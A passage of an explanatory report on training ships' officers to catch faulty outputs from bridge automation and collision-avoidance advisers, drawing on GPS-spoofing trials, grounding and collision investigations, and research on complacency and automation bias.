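# Training ships' officers to detect faulty recommendations from bridge automation

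## What bridge automation does and what the officer must check

A merchant ship at sea always has an officer of the watch, the deck officer currently in charge of navigation on the bridge. In open water that officer rarely steers by hand. An autopilot holds the course, a satellite receiver supplies the position and a radar computer tracks other ships. Some bridges now also have a collision-avoidance adviser, software that assesses nearby traffic and recommends a change of course or speed. All of this equipment sometimes fails, and some failures look like normal operation. The officer then faces a faulty recommendation, which is advice or a reassuring display that would lead to an unsafe action, or to no action when one is needed. Shipowners and regulators expect the officer to notice. Training officers to do so borrows heavily from aviation because few researchers have tested such training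 on seafarers.

Aylward's doctoral thesis, *Towards an understanding of the consequences of technology-driven decision support* (2022), cites a review of accidents from 2002 to 2016 in which "ineffective or inappropriate use of technology" contributed to 31% of the collisions and 39% of the groundings. These figures give only a rough idea of the stakes, because the category is broad and surely includes many cases where the equipment worked and the officer misused it.

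### What each instrument supplies

STCW, the international convention on seafarers' training and watchkeeping, sets out what an officer must do before taking over a watch. According to AMSA's *Watchkeeping Standards* (2013), a reprint of the convention's watchkeeping text by Australia's maritime safety regulator, an officer relieving the watch at midnight waits for full night vision and confirms the ship's position, course and speed, the errors of the compasses, the condition of the equipment and the movements of ships nearby. Most of this information now comes from screens, so it matters where each screen gets its data.

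The ship's position comes from a GNSS (satellite positioning) receiver, which uses GPS or a similar system. The receiver sends the position to the ECDIS, the electronic chart display that shows where the ship is and its planned route. If the satellite position is wrong, the ship symbol on the chart will be in the wrong place. Officers used to work out the position themselves and pencil it on a paper chart. Aylward describes how their work has moved towards planning and monitoring with ECDIS.

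The gyrocompass finds true north from the earth's rotation, without using satellites, and supplies the ship's heading to several other instruments. The radar uses the heading to turn the direction of an echo into a true bearing, and the autopilot steers by it, so one wrong heading can cause errors on several displays at once. The autopilot compares the actual heading with the ordered one and moves the rudder to reduce the difference. In its simplest mode it only holds the heading, so a current can push the ship sideways off her track while her heading still matches the order. When linked to the ECDIS, the autopilot can follow the planned route instead, but it then depends on the satellite position too.

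The officer has two main electronic sources of information about traffic, radar and AIS. Radar sends out pulses and times the echoes to measure the distance and direction of anything that reflects well enough. A plotting function called ARPA tracks each echo and calculates the other ship's course and speed. Radar needs no cooperation from the other vessel, but small or poor echoes may escape detection, as the STCW text warns. AIS is the radio system by which ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed. It gives the officer a name and a clean symbol for the other vessel, provided that vessel has a transmitter, has switched it on and is sending correct data.

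### One encounter in numbers

Suppose the officer's ship is heading north at 12 knots. Another ship lies 6 nautical miles to the east and 6 miles further north, heading west at 12 knots. In half an hour, both will reach the point where their tracks cross, and they will collide.

Navigators describe such an encounter by the closest point of approach (CPA), which is the predicted closest distance between the ships, and the time until they reach it (TCPA). Here the CPA is zero and the TCPA is 30 minutes. If the other ship started 7 miles east and 5 miles north instead, the TCPA would still be 30 minutes, but the CPA would be 1.4 miles and the other ship would pass astern. The starting range is almost the same in both cases, about 8.5 miles, so an officer could not tell them apart by glancing at the distance.

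The calculation is short. Let r be the other ship's position relative to one's own and v its velocity relative to one's own, each written as (east, north). Then:

TCPA = −(r · v) / |v|²

CPA = |r + v × TCPA|

In the second case r is (7, 5) and v is (−12, −12), so the TCPA is 144/288 of an hour, or 30 minutes. Both results hold only if neither ship alters course or speed, and any error in r or v carries through to them.

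The officer can test the answer without a computer by taking compass bearings of the other ship by eye. In the collision case, the bearing stays at 045 degrees throughout the approach. In the safe case, it starts at 054 and reaches 063 after 15 minutes. A fixed compass error does not affect this check, which depends on whether the bearing changes. STCW requires frequent and accurate bearings of approaching ships in clear weather, though AMSA reproduces the convention's caution that a changing bearing does not guarantee safety near a very large ship, near a tow or at close range.

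### From traffic picture to recommendation

A collision-avoidance adviser uses the same data but also recommends manoeuvres. Aylward studied one in a full-mission simulator, a replica bridge with working controls and a projected outside view. The system gathered the speeds and distances of surrounding ships. It then applied the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea, to work out which ship had to give way and which had to stand on, meaning hold its course and speed. Finally, it suggested a manoeuvre to the officer, such as slowing down or changing course.

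In the collision case above, the other ship is crossing from the starboard (right-hand) side, so the officer's own ship must give way. An immediate turn of 30 degrees to starboard would increase the CPA from zero to about 2.2 miles. An officer can judge that by eye with two ships, but with nine, software that can check a turn against every tracked vessel is useful. NAVDEC, a commercial adviser that its developers first proposed in 2012, uses preset limits of distance and time to plan manoeuvres that comply with the COLREGs.

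Those limits deserve some suspicion because the COLREGs define no safe passing distance, as the U.S. Coast Guard points out in its answers to common questions, and leave much to the "good seamanship" of the bridge crew. Whoever configured the software had to choose a number where the rules call for judgement. A recommendation can therefore be unsuitable even when every sensor is working. For example, a one-mile limit that makes sense in the open ocean may be impossible to keep in a crowded strait.

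### Display, advice and control

Researchers, including Aylward, often divide automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The officer sees the results of the first two in much the same way, on a display, so there are three different checking tasks.

When using a display such as the radar, AIS or ECDIS, the officer must check whether it matches the actual situation, including whether anything is missing from the display. The decision is still entirely the officer's.

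When a system recommends a manoeuvre, the officer must check the recommendation as well as the inputs behind it. The Maritime Executive's *Accurate Launches 'Wheelhouse Co-Navigator' to Test Autonomy from Bridge*, a company release from December 2026, describes one such system. Drishtipatha, from the Indian firm Accurate Industrial Controls, uses radar to assess collision risk, sounds an alarm and gives avoidance advice that the maker says follows the COLREGs. The crew keep the helm. They must check that the recommended turn breaks no rule, leads into no shallow water and creates no new conflict with a vessel the software has not tracked. They must also check for danger when the system gives no advice, because it may have missed a ship.

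The officer's job changes again when the automation carries out the manoeuvre itself. HiNAS Control, from HD Hyundai's subsidiary Avikus, can steer the ship around traffic. Announcing a sale in January, Avikus (2026) wrote that the system sets routes and "navigates without crew intervention". By July, Avikus (2026) described it as a support system that assists crews. The two descriptions imply rather different roles for the officer, but under either one, someone has to know what the system is about to do, confirm that the ship is doing it, and leave enough time to take over. STCW already sets similar requirements for the ordinary autopilot. The officer must test it manually at least once a watch and must allow for the need to change to manual steering "in good time". The convention calls it highly dangerous to let a situation reach the point where an officer alone on the bridge has to break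 off the lookout to take emergency action.

### Why a screen does not discharge the lookout duty

Rule 5 of the COLREGs requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means" (*COLREG*, 2026). Electronic means therefore supplement eyes and ears. The U.S. Coast Guard likewise says that the duty to use all available means implies using radar, but that radar remains secondary to a lookout by sight and hearing. Rule 7, on judging the risk of collision, prohibits assumptions based on scanty information, especially scanty radar information.

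A ship with working radar must also make proper use of it, and by the same reasoning an officer who switched off a helpful adviser might have to justify that decision after a collision. But the officer may not let the adviser replace the lookout. In American law, eCFR's *Lookouts* assigns the lookout function to a member of the navigational watch, and therefore to a person. STCW requires that person to give the task full attention and, on all but small ships, does not count someone who is steering as the lookout. The officer may be the sole lookout only in daylight, after weighing weather, visibility, traffic and nearby dangers, and with help immediately available.

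There is a practical reason behind the legal one. An unlit wooden boat with no AIS may exist only as a shape on the water, and a fog signal reaches the ear before anything appears on a chart. The Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, quotes a senior accident investigator on collisions involving merchant ships that Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch examined over a ten-year period. In 43% of them the watchkeeper either never knew about the other vessel before impact or noticed it too late to avoid it. The figure is some years old and covers only cases serious enough to investigate. It also includes officers who were asleep or absent, whom no cross-check would have helped. (A cross-check means comparing a system's output with a source that does not share its inputs.)

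### Four ways of getting it wrong

Human-factors researchers have names for the different ways people fail when they check automation. People lump these failures together in everyday speech, but they require different training exercises.

Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its possible failures warrant. An officer who stops taking radar ranges off headlands after the satellite position has matched them for months is complacent, even if nothing goes wrong. British and Danish accident investigators who studied ECDIS in use found conditions that encourage complacency. Aylward reports their finding that officers learn to distrust the display and verify the position by other means, but rarely find a significant discrepancy.

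Automation bias is giving an automated system's output more weight than the other evidence justifies. An officer can check the system and still show this bias. For example, an officer takes three compass bearings of a crossing ship and they are all the same, which points to a collision, but the screen shows a closest point of approach (CPA) of 1.4 miles. The officer decides that the bearings must have been sloppy.

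The other two terms describe the mistake that follows. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not report it. For example, a fishing boat with a weak echo and no AIS sets off no alarm, and the officer never notices it. A commission error is following wrong advice despite available evidence against it. For example, the adviser recommends a turn to starboard, and the officer makes the turn even though the boat's lights are plainly visible on that side.

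Seafarers are aware of the danger. Jirak and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, surveyed professionals and students through the Antwerp Maritime Academy between December 2025 and April 2026. The 66 people who completed the survey, about half of them captains or watch officers, judged two traffic situations from still images, first alone and then with a simulated assistant. They mostly welcomed the assistant as support and said they were unlikely to change their decision because of it. In open answers, they worried about failed sensors, false satellite signals and junior officers who would stop judging traffic for themselves. But the simulated assistant was always right, so the survey did not test whether they would have caught a bad recommendation.

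### AI watchkeeping at sea in 2026

Products of this kind are now in commercial service on a small part of the world fleet. The best-documented rollout among shipowners is at Seaspan, where Torsten Pedersen, who has since moved to CMA CGM, helped expand the Orca AI watchkeeping assistant from limited trials to 100 ships. In The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill* (September 2026), he describes using the system's data to review arrivals and departures and give captains feedback, which is a different use from advising the officer in the moment. The article credits the programme with immediate safety improvements but gives no figures. Pedersen doubts that the technology does much for a poorly motivated crew, and Orca AI's chief executive, Yarden Gross, says that a human will always remain in the loop.

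Avikus reports larger numbers, but they include orders for ships that may not be sailing yet. HD Hyundai has fitted HiNAS Control as standard on the ships it builds since 2023, and Avikus counts more than 500 cumulative orders. For retrofits to existing ships, the company claimed just over 100 units in January 2026, after signing a contract for 40 vessels of the South Korean line HMM. Another Korean line, KMTC, will have fourteen equipped ships once its July order is complete. Even if all 500 orders were already sailing, they and Seaspan's 100 ships would make up less than 1% of the roughly 74,000 merchant vessels that Aylward cites for 2021. This is only a rough indication of scale, because it leaves out other suppliers and customers.

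*HD Hyundai Avikus Receives World's First Type Approval*, in The Asia Business Daily, reports that HiNAS Control received type approval in April 2026 from DNV, a Norwegian classification society that certifies ships and their equipment. According to Avikus, DNV examined collision avoidance, alarms, the information display and ship control, and the system can now be installed on ships without additional verification. The approval covers the equipment and does not establish that a given officer will notice when it is wrong.

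Polaris Shipping's "conditional unmanned bridge", which has drawn attention as the next step, is still a paper study. In June 2026 Polaris, Avikus, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and the American classification society ABS agreed to develop the concept for one of Polaris's 325,000-tonne ore carriers. ABS (2026) describes a bridge that the crew would leave empty only under defined low-risk conditions, such as open-ocean passage. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* notes that saving labour hours is part of the appeal.

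Leaving the bridge unattended is hard to reconcile with the watchkeeping text that AMSA reproduced, which forbids it at any time. Supporters of the idea look instead to the MASS Code, the International Maritime Organization's 2026 safety code for ships that can operate with varying independence from people. The code took effect on 1 July as a non-mandatory instrument. Under the code, the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). Polaris is to supply data on how quickly its crews respond, which will help to decide when the bridge may be left unattended. An officer called back by an alarm would have to judge the system's recommendation without having taken any bearings or seen the earlier traffic.

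## How bridge systems go wrong and what reveals the fault

Bridge systems go wrong in four main ways. A sensor supplies false data, the software misses an object or mistakes it for something else, an advisory system gives poor advice despite having correct data, or the equipment is in a mode or setting the officer does not expect.

| Failure | Symptom | What still agrees | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
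| False sensor input, such as a drifting satellite position | Often none: the ship symbol stays on the planned track | ECDIS, both satellite receivers, the ship's own AIS broadcast, a track-following autopilot | Radar range or compass bearing of a charted object, depth of water |
| Undetected or misclassified object | Clear water on the screen, or the wrong type of vessel | The list of tracked ships, the CPA alarm and the adviser | Eyes and ears, lights and shapes, a radar echo with no track attached |
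| Poor recommendation from correct data | A plausible course with an acceptable CPA | Every sensor | The chart, the COLREGs, the view from the other ship |
| Wrong mode or setting | The ship does not respond as ordered, or an alarm stays silent | Every sensor | The mode indicator, and ordered rudder or thruster angle compared with actual angle |

Displays that share a sensor agree even when the sensor is wrong, so their agreement is not evidence that the sensor is right. A second satellite receiver will reveal a broken one, but it won't reveal a false signal, because the signal reaches both. Displays can also agree on a wrong gyrocompass heading, a fault that researchers have used in an experiment with seafarers. Comparing the heading with the magnetic compass would expose the fault.

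### A satellite position that drifts

Spoofing means sending false satellite signals so that a receiver reports a wrong position. Suppose a ship is following a planned track due north at 12 knots, with the autopilot linked to the ECDIS, and the track passes 5 nautical miles west of a headland. Ten minutes before the ship passes the headland, a spoofer begins to shift her reported position west by 0.1 miles a minute. The autopilot steers east to keep the reported position on the track. The ECDIS shows the ship on her track throughout, but after ten minutes she is a mile east of it and 4 miles from the headland instead of 5.

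The officer can detect the false satellite signals by comparing the radar range to the headland with the distance on the chart from the ship symbol to the same headland. At the start, both are 5.4 miles. After five minutes, the chart distance is 5.1 miles and the radar range is 4.6. After ten minutes, the chart distance is 5.0 miles and the radar range is 4.0. Radar measures range by timing its own echoes, so the false signals do not affect it.

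A single range reveals only the part of the error that lies towards or away from the headland. If the spoofer had shifted the position a mile along the track instead, the final figures would be 5.1 miles on the chart and 5.0 on radar, and few officers would worry about a tenth of a mile. A compass bearing of the headland would reveal the error, because it would differ from the charted bearing by about 11 degrees.

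Radar and chart also disagree in ordinary use. Bhatti and Humphreys point out in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* that the shoreline moves with the tide, charts lack fine detail and radar has errors. Many crews therefore do not trust the comparison. One small mismatch is little evidence of a fault, but a gap that grows from one range to the next is much harder to attribute to these causes.

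The drift in this example is unrealistically fast. A tenth of a mile a minute is 6 knots, and the autopilot would have to point the ship 30 degrees to the right of her track to hold the line, which an alert officer should question. A patient spoofer would go more slowly. At one knot, the same mile takes an hour and the heading is only about 5 degrees off the track, as it might be in an ordinary current.

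That resemblance to a current limits how well the other instruments can reveal the error. Dead reckoning estimates the ship's position from her course and speed since the last known position. Bhatti and Humphreys found that even with the best combination of compass, speed log and mathematical model of the ship's motion, it could not reliably detect a subtle attack before the ship was in danger. Comparing radar echoes with charted coasts and buoys helps considerably. But radar alone is unlikely to reveal the error when the ship is beyond radar range of land, which they put at about 20 kilometres, and few other ships are nearby.

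### Which collision data depend on the ship's own position

Radar measures where another ship is relative to one's own and how that changes. The calculation does not use the ship's latitude and longitude, so a false satellite position does not affect the radar CPA and TCPA. Bhatti and Humphreys note that the radar plotting computer can calculate both even without a compass or speed log. It uses satellite data only for extras, such as giving a target's latitude and longitude or fixing the picture relative to the ground. When the picture is fixed relative to the ground, a false position can make echoes from land appear to slide across the screen, which is a useful warning.

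With AIS, a ship's bridge equipment compares the position another ship broadcasts with the satellite position of its own ship. An error in either position changes the result.

In the earlier collision case, the other ship is 6 miles east and 6 miles north. If the reported position of the officer's own ship is a steady mile too far west, radar still gives a CPA of zero, but AIS puts the other ship 7 miles east and 6 miles north. Then r is (7, 6), v is still (−12, −12), and the CPA is 12/√288, or about 0.7 miles. An adviser that relied on AIS would show a close pass when the ships were on a collision course. Some radars merge a ship's AIS and radar positions into a single target, so an officer needs to know which position the merged symbol uses.

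A ship with a false position can therefore still avoid other ships by radar and by eye, although it is broadcasting misleading data to them. Submerged rocks are the greater worry, because radar cannot show anything below the surface and an echo sounder measures depth only directly beneath the ship. To avoid them, the crew depend on the chart and on knowing their position on it.

### The White Rose of Drachs

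Bhatti and Humphreys tried this kind of attack in June 2013 on the White Rose of Drachs, a 65-metre yacht sailing in the Mediterranean, with the support of her captain and crew. A spoofer on the upper aft deck picked up the genuine GPS signals and transmitted counterfeits towards the ship's antennas above the bridge. The counterfeits started faint and grew stronger until they overpowered the real signals, according to Inside GNSS's *GPS Spoofing Experiment Knocks Ship off Course*.

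The researchers began by moving the reported position sideways at 0.5 metres a second, about the speed of a one-knot current. The captain steered to keep the reported position within 200 metres of the planned line, and his corrections took the yacht itself away from that line. When the error reached 200 metres, they raised the rate to 2 metres a second. At 700 metres they stopped increasing the error, which left the yacht on a course parallel to the planned one. No alarm sounded. Humphreys told Inside GNSS that everyone could feel the ship turn while the chart display showed a straight line.

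The researchers later ran the recorded data through a detection program they had designed. It compared the GPS positions with the compass heading and an assumed speed, because the yacht's speed log was not working. The program missed the slow drift. It caught the faster one before the error reached 700 metres in four of five runs. The five runs differed only in when the program made its first check.

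The trial is good evidence that a spoofer can steer a ship by misleading its crew. It is weaker evidence about how vigilant crews are, because this crew was helping with the experiment and had little reason to look for a fault. It doesn't show whether an unsuspecting officer near a coast would have taken a radar range.

### Interference in the Gulf of Oman

Ships in some waters now meet interference on ordinary voyages. It includes both spoofing, which imitates satellite signals, and jamming, which drowns them out. During the conflict between Iran and Israel in June 2025, the maritime data company Windward recorded disrupted AIS signals around the Iranian ports of Asaluyeh and Bandar Abbas. Ship operators reported false positions, lost signals and false vessel identities, according to Windward's *GPS Jamming Falsely Placed VLCC Front Eagle in Iran Prior to Collision*.

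The Front Eagle, a tanker carrying about 2 million barrels of crude oil, collided with another tanker, the Adalynn, shortly after midnight on 17 June. According to the tracking firm TankerTrackers, cited by gCaptain, the Front Eagle was heading south at 13.1 knots when she turned to starboard and struck the Adalynn, which was moving at 4.8 knots. Both ships caught fire, and the United Arab Emirates coast guard evacuated the Adalynn's 24 crew.

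GPS interference may not have caused the collision. MarineLink's *UAE Cites "Navigational Error" as Crash Cause Near Strait of Hormuz* (2025) reports the Emirati energy ministry's preliminary view that one of the ships had probably misjudged her navigation. The ministry drew no link to interference. The Front Eagle's owner, Frontline, also called the collision a navigational incident unrelated to the conflict, in a statement carried by Lloyd's List, and said that a full investigation would follow. However, Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding* reports that someone was interfering with GPS in the area at the time, and Windward found that jamming had earlier made the Front Eagle appear to be in Iran.

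On this evidence, interference was present but has not been established as a cause. A false satellite position would still have left the radar CPA usable on both bridges. A false position is more likely to cause a grounding than a collision, and Inside GNSS mentions that the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground the previous month and that interference was blamed.

### Royal Majesty, 1995

Bridge systems can show a false position without being attacked. On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. She was about 17 miles from where her watch officers thought she was, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

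The trouble had started 52 minutes after departure, when the GPS antenna cable came apart. The receiver switched to dead reckoning and kept sending positions to the autopilot. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the autopilot was not programmed to detect the change or the markers that flagged the data as invalid. The autopilot no longer corrected for wind, current or sea, and an east-northeasterly wind and sea gradually pushed the ship off her track.

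The autopilot had an off-track alarm that compared the GPS position with the autopilot's dead-reckoned position, with a limit of 200 metres according to the National Transportation Safety Board. But the GPS receiver was now dead reckoning too, from the same kinds of compass and speed data, so the two positions stayed close together as both became inaccurate. This was a false sensor input that began with an unnoticed change of mode, and real cases often combine categories in this way.

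The crew had several chances to notice the fault. The GPS receiver had indications for dead reckoning (DR) and for the lack of a valid satellite solution (SOL). The ship also had Loran-C, a land-based radio positioning system independent of GPS. Bhatti and Humphreys recount that the crew misidentified one buoy and ignored the absence of another. Shortly before the grounding, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the report but did nothing, according to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal*. Someone increased the radar's range scale only after the ship had run aground, and the coast of Nantucket appeared about 10 miles to the northwest.

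GPS had worked so well on earlier voyages that the officers kept trusting it and explained away everything that did not fit. The National Transportation Safety Board listed inadequate international training standards for officers on ships with electronic and integrated bridges as a contributing factor, along with inadequate standards for designing, installing and testing such bridges. Bhatti and Humphreys are more critical of the crew, who they think acted against proper training. Both views can be true, because an officer may know that he should confirm a buoy and still not know what the letters DR on one display imply for the autopilot.

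Manufacturers later made the loss of satellite signals more obvious, and duplicate receivers became standard. Neither change helps much against spoofing, because the signals do not disappear and both receivers show the same false position.

### Missed ships and poor advice

An adviser plans its course without accounting for untracked vessels, such as the fishing boat with the weak echo described earlier. The officer may still see the boat itself or a faint radar echo with no symbol attached.

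Misclassification is harder to notice because the ship does appear on the screen. Suppose a trawler is approaching from port at night, and her AIS broadcast describes her as an ordinary power-driven vessel. Such a vessel crossing from port would have to give way, so the adviser recommends holding course and speed. But the COLREGs require a power-driven ship to keep clear of a vessel engaged in fishing. Radar and AIS both give the trawler's correct position, course and speed, so comparing them would not reveal the error. The officer can see her green light above a white one from the bridge window, which shows that she is trawling and that the advice is wrong.

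Comparing sensors does not help when the data are correct but the advice is poor. In the crossing encounter above, with all positions correct, an adviser with a one-mile limit and instructions to deviate as little as possible would recommend a turn of about 14 degrees to starboard, which produces a CPA of one mile. Under Rule 8 of the COLREGs, however, an alteration should, if circumstances allow, be large enough for the other ship to notice readily by eye or radar. A turn of 14 degrees may not be, especially at night. The other ship's officer could conclude that nobody is giving way and turn as well. To catch this fault, the officer receiving the advice has to consider how the turn will look from the other bridge.

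These examples are hypothetical. The groundings of the Royal Majesty, the Priscilla and the Manawanui involved problems with position, mode and settings, so they offer little direct evidence about how well officers notice when a system misses a ship or makes a bad recommendation.

### Priscilla, 2018

The ECDIS on the Priscilla showed the correct position, but the officer of the watch did not use it, according to the Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Report on the investigation of the grounding of the general cargo vessel* (2019). The 89-metre cargo ship was carrying fertiliser from Lithuania to England and, on 18 July 2018, was approaching the Pentland Firth, between Orkney and the Scottish mainland.

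When the officer took over at 02:00, the autopilot was following the planned track from the ECDIS. He switched to a separate autopilot that only held a compass heading of 279 degrees. Investigators found no reason for this beyond personal preference, and the ship had no policy on which autopilot to use. A southerly tidal stream carried the ship off the planned track. The officer spent about two hours in the bridge chair watching music videos on his phone, and may have fallen asleep at times.

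At about 04:00 he looked at the radar and realised that the ship was to the left of her track. He had ample time to go back, but decided to pass between two islands he could see on the radar, without consulting the ECDIS or adding chart data to the radar picture. The gap was a shallow reef. The chart display would have corrected the misleading impression from radar, the reverse of the spoofing example.

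The Pentland Skerries lighthouse, visible from the bridge, was a simpler clue. On the planned route, it should have appeared on the port bow and moved steadily left. Investigators replayed the ship's AIS track in a bridge simulator and found that the lighthouse had stayed on the starboard bow for about an hour before the grounding. The passage plan did not list which lights to expect or where, so even if the officer had looked, he would have had nothing to compare the view with.

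Shetland Coastguard radioed the officer at about 04:30, when the rocks were 2 miles ahead, and he replied that he would alter course. At 04:39 the Orkney traffic service warned him again and told him repeatedly that there was clear water to the south. The ship was heading west, so south was to port, but he asked whether he should go to starboard. During this call he finally put the chart data on the radar and saw the reef. He turned to starboard, and the ship struck the reef at 04:43 at 7 knots.

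The ECDIS could have sounded an alarm much earlier if anyone had set a safety corridor, a band on either side of the track that triggers a warning when the ship leaves it. Its depth alarm used the 10-metre contour and went off seconds before impact. The investigators thought the 20-metre contour would have been more useful. The crew had also left the bridge watch alarm off, which sounds if the officer does not reset it every 12 minutes.

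The master, the chief officer and the officer of the watch had all taken a general ECDIS course and completed familiarisation with the system on board, using a checklist that included safety corridors. Yet the Marine Accident Investigation Branch concluded that the ship's officers were unaware of the importance of critical safety settings and could not operate the system safely and confidently. Completing a course was evidently poor proof of competence. Better ECDIS training might have produced an earlier alarm, but practice in spotting faulty displays would have done little to help an officer who was not looking at them.

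### HMNZS Manawanui, 2024

On 5 October 2024, the New Zealand navy ship Manawanui was surveying the seabed beside a reef off Samoa when a problem arose. The bridge team noticed it quickly but misidentified it. The ship steered with azimuth thrusters, propellers that swivel to direct their thrust. The Royal New Zealand Navy's *Court of Inquiry* reconstructed the sequence of events from the ship's voyage data recorder.

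At about 18:13 the ship went into autopilot on a heading of 340 degrees, towards the reef. At 18:14:47 the officer of the watch tried to turn to starboard with the thruster controls. Those controls could change course only in manual mode, so the ship stayed on its heading. He applied more angle and power. An ECDIS alarm began sounding at 18:15:20, but no one comments on it in the recording. By 18:15:57 he had told his supervisor that there was "no steering to starboard".

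He then ordered the thrusters astern at full power, but they continued to drive the ship ahead, and she accelerated from about 6 knots to 10.7. She first touched the reef at 18:17:59, a little over three minutes after the failed turn, and ran on for another 365 metres. No one thought to disengage the autopilot until 18:27:40, when the ship was already stuck. The crew abandoned her that evening and she sank the next day.

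The officer had recognised a fault in just over a minute, but the team misdiagnosed it, deciding that they had lost control of the thrusters when the equipment was working normally. The recorder shows a clear difference between the thruster angle that the officer ordered and the actual angle, but a real breakdown could produce the same difference. The control mode distinguished the two explanations. According to the Court's reconstruction, the ship had switched between autopilot and manual control four times in the nine minutes up to 18:13, which must have made it easier to lose track of the mode. Within half a minute of the last switch, the officer and his supervisor were discussing machinery breakdown drills.

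The team could have recovered without diagnosing the problem correctly. The first step on the emergency card for a thruster failure was to switch from autopilot to manual control, which would have fixed the actual problem too, but nobody followed the card.

The New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025) found serious gaps in training. Neither the commanding officer nor the supervisor held the navy's endorsement for operating this ship, and the supervisor had not completed all the thruster courses. The officer of the watch held an endorsement, but the Court decided that he was not eligible for it because he too had missed required courses. It concluded that these deficiencies, together with inexperience in planning and conducting such surveys, had contributed to the grounding. Training was one of twelve contributing factors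 the Court identified. The crew had also planned engineering breakdown drills for that morning, but the Court heard that they did not hold them because the ship was too close to the reef.

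## Why officers miss faulty recommendations

The Priscilla's officer of the watch was busy with his phone and never collected the evidence that the ship was off track. The Royal Majesty's second officer had the lookout's report but gave it too little weight. Psychologists have studied both kinds of failure for decades, mostly outside shipping, though a few recent experiments involve navigators.

### How checking fades

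In 2010 the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias are largely problems of attention. They described a sequence of steps that applies well to a ship's bridge.

Officers start to miss faulty recommendations because their equipment is reliable. An officer who checks the satellite position by radar every half hour and always finds it correct has good reason to trust the receiver.

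Officers also have other work to do, such as filling in the logbook, finishing a port form or answering a radio call. They have to neglect something, and monitoring the automation is the obvious choice because the automation seems to be working without help. Complacency occurs mainly when people have several tasks at once. Someone whose only task is to watch the automation usually does it fairly well.

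Officers therefore check the receiver less often, perhaps once an hour and then once a watch. As long as the receiver is right, the passage is safe whether or not they check, so they save a few minutes and learn that skipping a check does no harm. Only a failure could correct that belief, and real failures are too rare to do so in time.

On this account, even diligent, careful officers can miss faulty recommendations, so reminding them to stay vigilant is a weak remedy. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not remove it.

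A small simulator experiment from 2023 gives some idea of where attention goes. In *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?*, Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues had 16 Berlin students take a simulated coaster through a Danish fjord, steering by hand on one route and using an autopilot on the other. Half of the students also had demanding side tasks, such as memorising a four-digit number. The experimenters froze the simulation without warning and asked the students about the situation.

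Students knew less about their situation under autopilot, and even less when their side tasks were heavier. The two effects added up, so the autopilot did not free up attention to offset the extra work. The largest losses were in anticipating what would happen next, such as the next change of course. Under autopilot, the students were also worse at counting nearby ships but slightly better at describing the buildings on the shore, so they were apparently still looking out of the window, but at the scenery instead of the other ships. None of them had nautical training, so the experiment shows how attention drifts in general but is weak evidence of how far a trained officer's attention would drift.

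### A drifting heading that 16 of 28 people missed

An experiment at Newcastle, published in 2022, put seafarers in a similar position. Fourteen were qualified officers preparing to become chief mates and 14 were cadets in the last phase of training, all with at least a year at sea. Each kept watch alone in a bridge simulator, on a bulk carrier heading north on autopilot at 14 knots, in daylight and light traffic. Each also had quizzes and forms to complete, which stood in for the paperwork of a real watch.

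After an oncoming ship passed, the gyrocompass began to drift. The autopilot followed the false heading, so the ship slowly turned while the display still read 000. As the ship turned, the magnetic compass clicked, and the clouds and other ships shifted in the view from the windows. An alarm sounded after 414 seconds, when the ship was 20 degrees off course.

Twelve people reacted, seven of them before the alarm. The fastest took 213 seconds. The other 16 did not react in the 11 minutes between the start of the drift and the end of the exercise, despite the alarm. Only one of those who finished more than half of their paperwork reacted to the fault, and only after the alarm.

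The attention account predicts the paperwork result, but because everyone had the same pack of paperwork, the experiment can't show whether the forms drew people away from the window or whether people who seldom looked out got more forms done. The order of the exercises seems to have mattered too. Nine of the successful participants had first done a separate exercise in which fire alarms kept ringing, and only three had done the drift exercise first. The researchers suspected that the alarms had left people more alert, but those people had also had longer to get used to the simulator.

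Half of the participants had taken some training in automated systems beyond the standard syllabus. Five of those 14 caught the drift, compared with seven of the other 14. The sample is far too small to show that extra courses do harm, but there is no evidence here that a general course on equipment helps anyone notice a fault. A Newcastle experiment in 2025 tested training aimed at the faults themselves.

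### Not looking and not believing

The 16 may have failed for different reasons. Someone absorbed in a quiz would not see the clouds move. But the alarm was audible, and anyone who heard it and carried on had discounted it, perhaps because the heading display looked normal. The researchers watched by camera and did not track eye movements, so they could not tell whether someone had missed the evidence or discounted it.

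*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment in which ten British breast-screening readers examined images with and without software prompts. For cancers that the software missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the software and 39% with it. Incorrect prompts also changed where the readers looked. A bridge screen that raises no alarm may similarly change where an officer looks. The officer would then make an omission error without ever weighing one source against another.

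Officers who don't look for evidence need different training from those who look and then explain it away. The first group needs a routine that doesn't depend on feeling suspicious, such as a visual sweep or a radar range at fixed times. The second group already has the routine and would dismiss extra bearings too. Practice with sources that disagree would help them, including working out which sources share an input and what action is safe while the disagreement lasts.

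How readily a navigator discounts a disagreement may depend on how the encounter began. *Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation* (Aylward, Weber and colleagues, 2022) reports what 19 Swedish navigators, seven of them students, thought of the adviser described earlier, which was made by the Finnish company Wärtsilä and applied the COLREGs to surrounding traffic. The navigators handled three-ship encounters of about 25 minutes each at Chalmers University of Technology, with and without the adviser, and then discussed it in groups.

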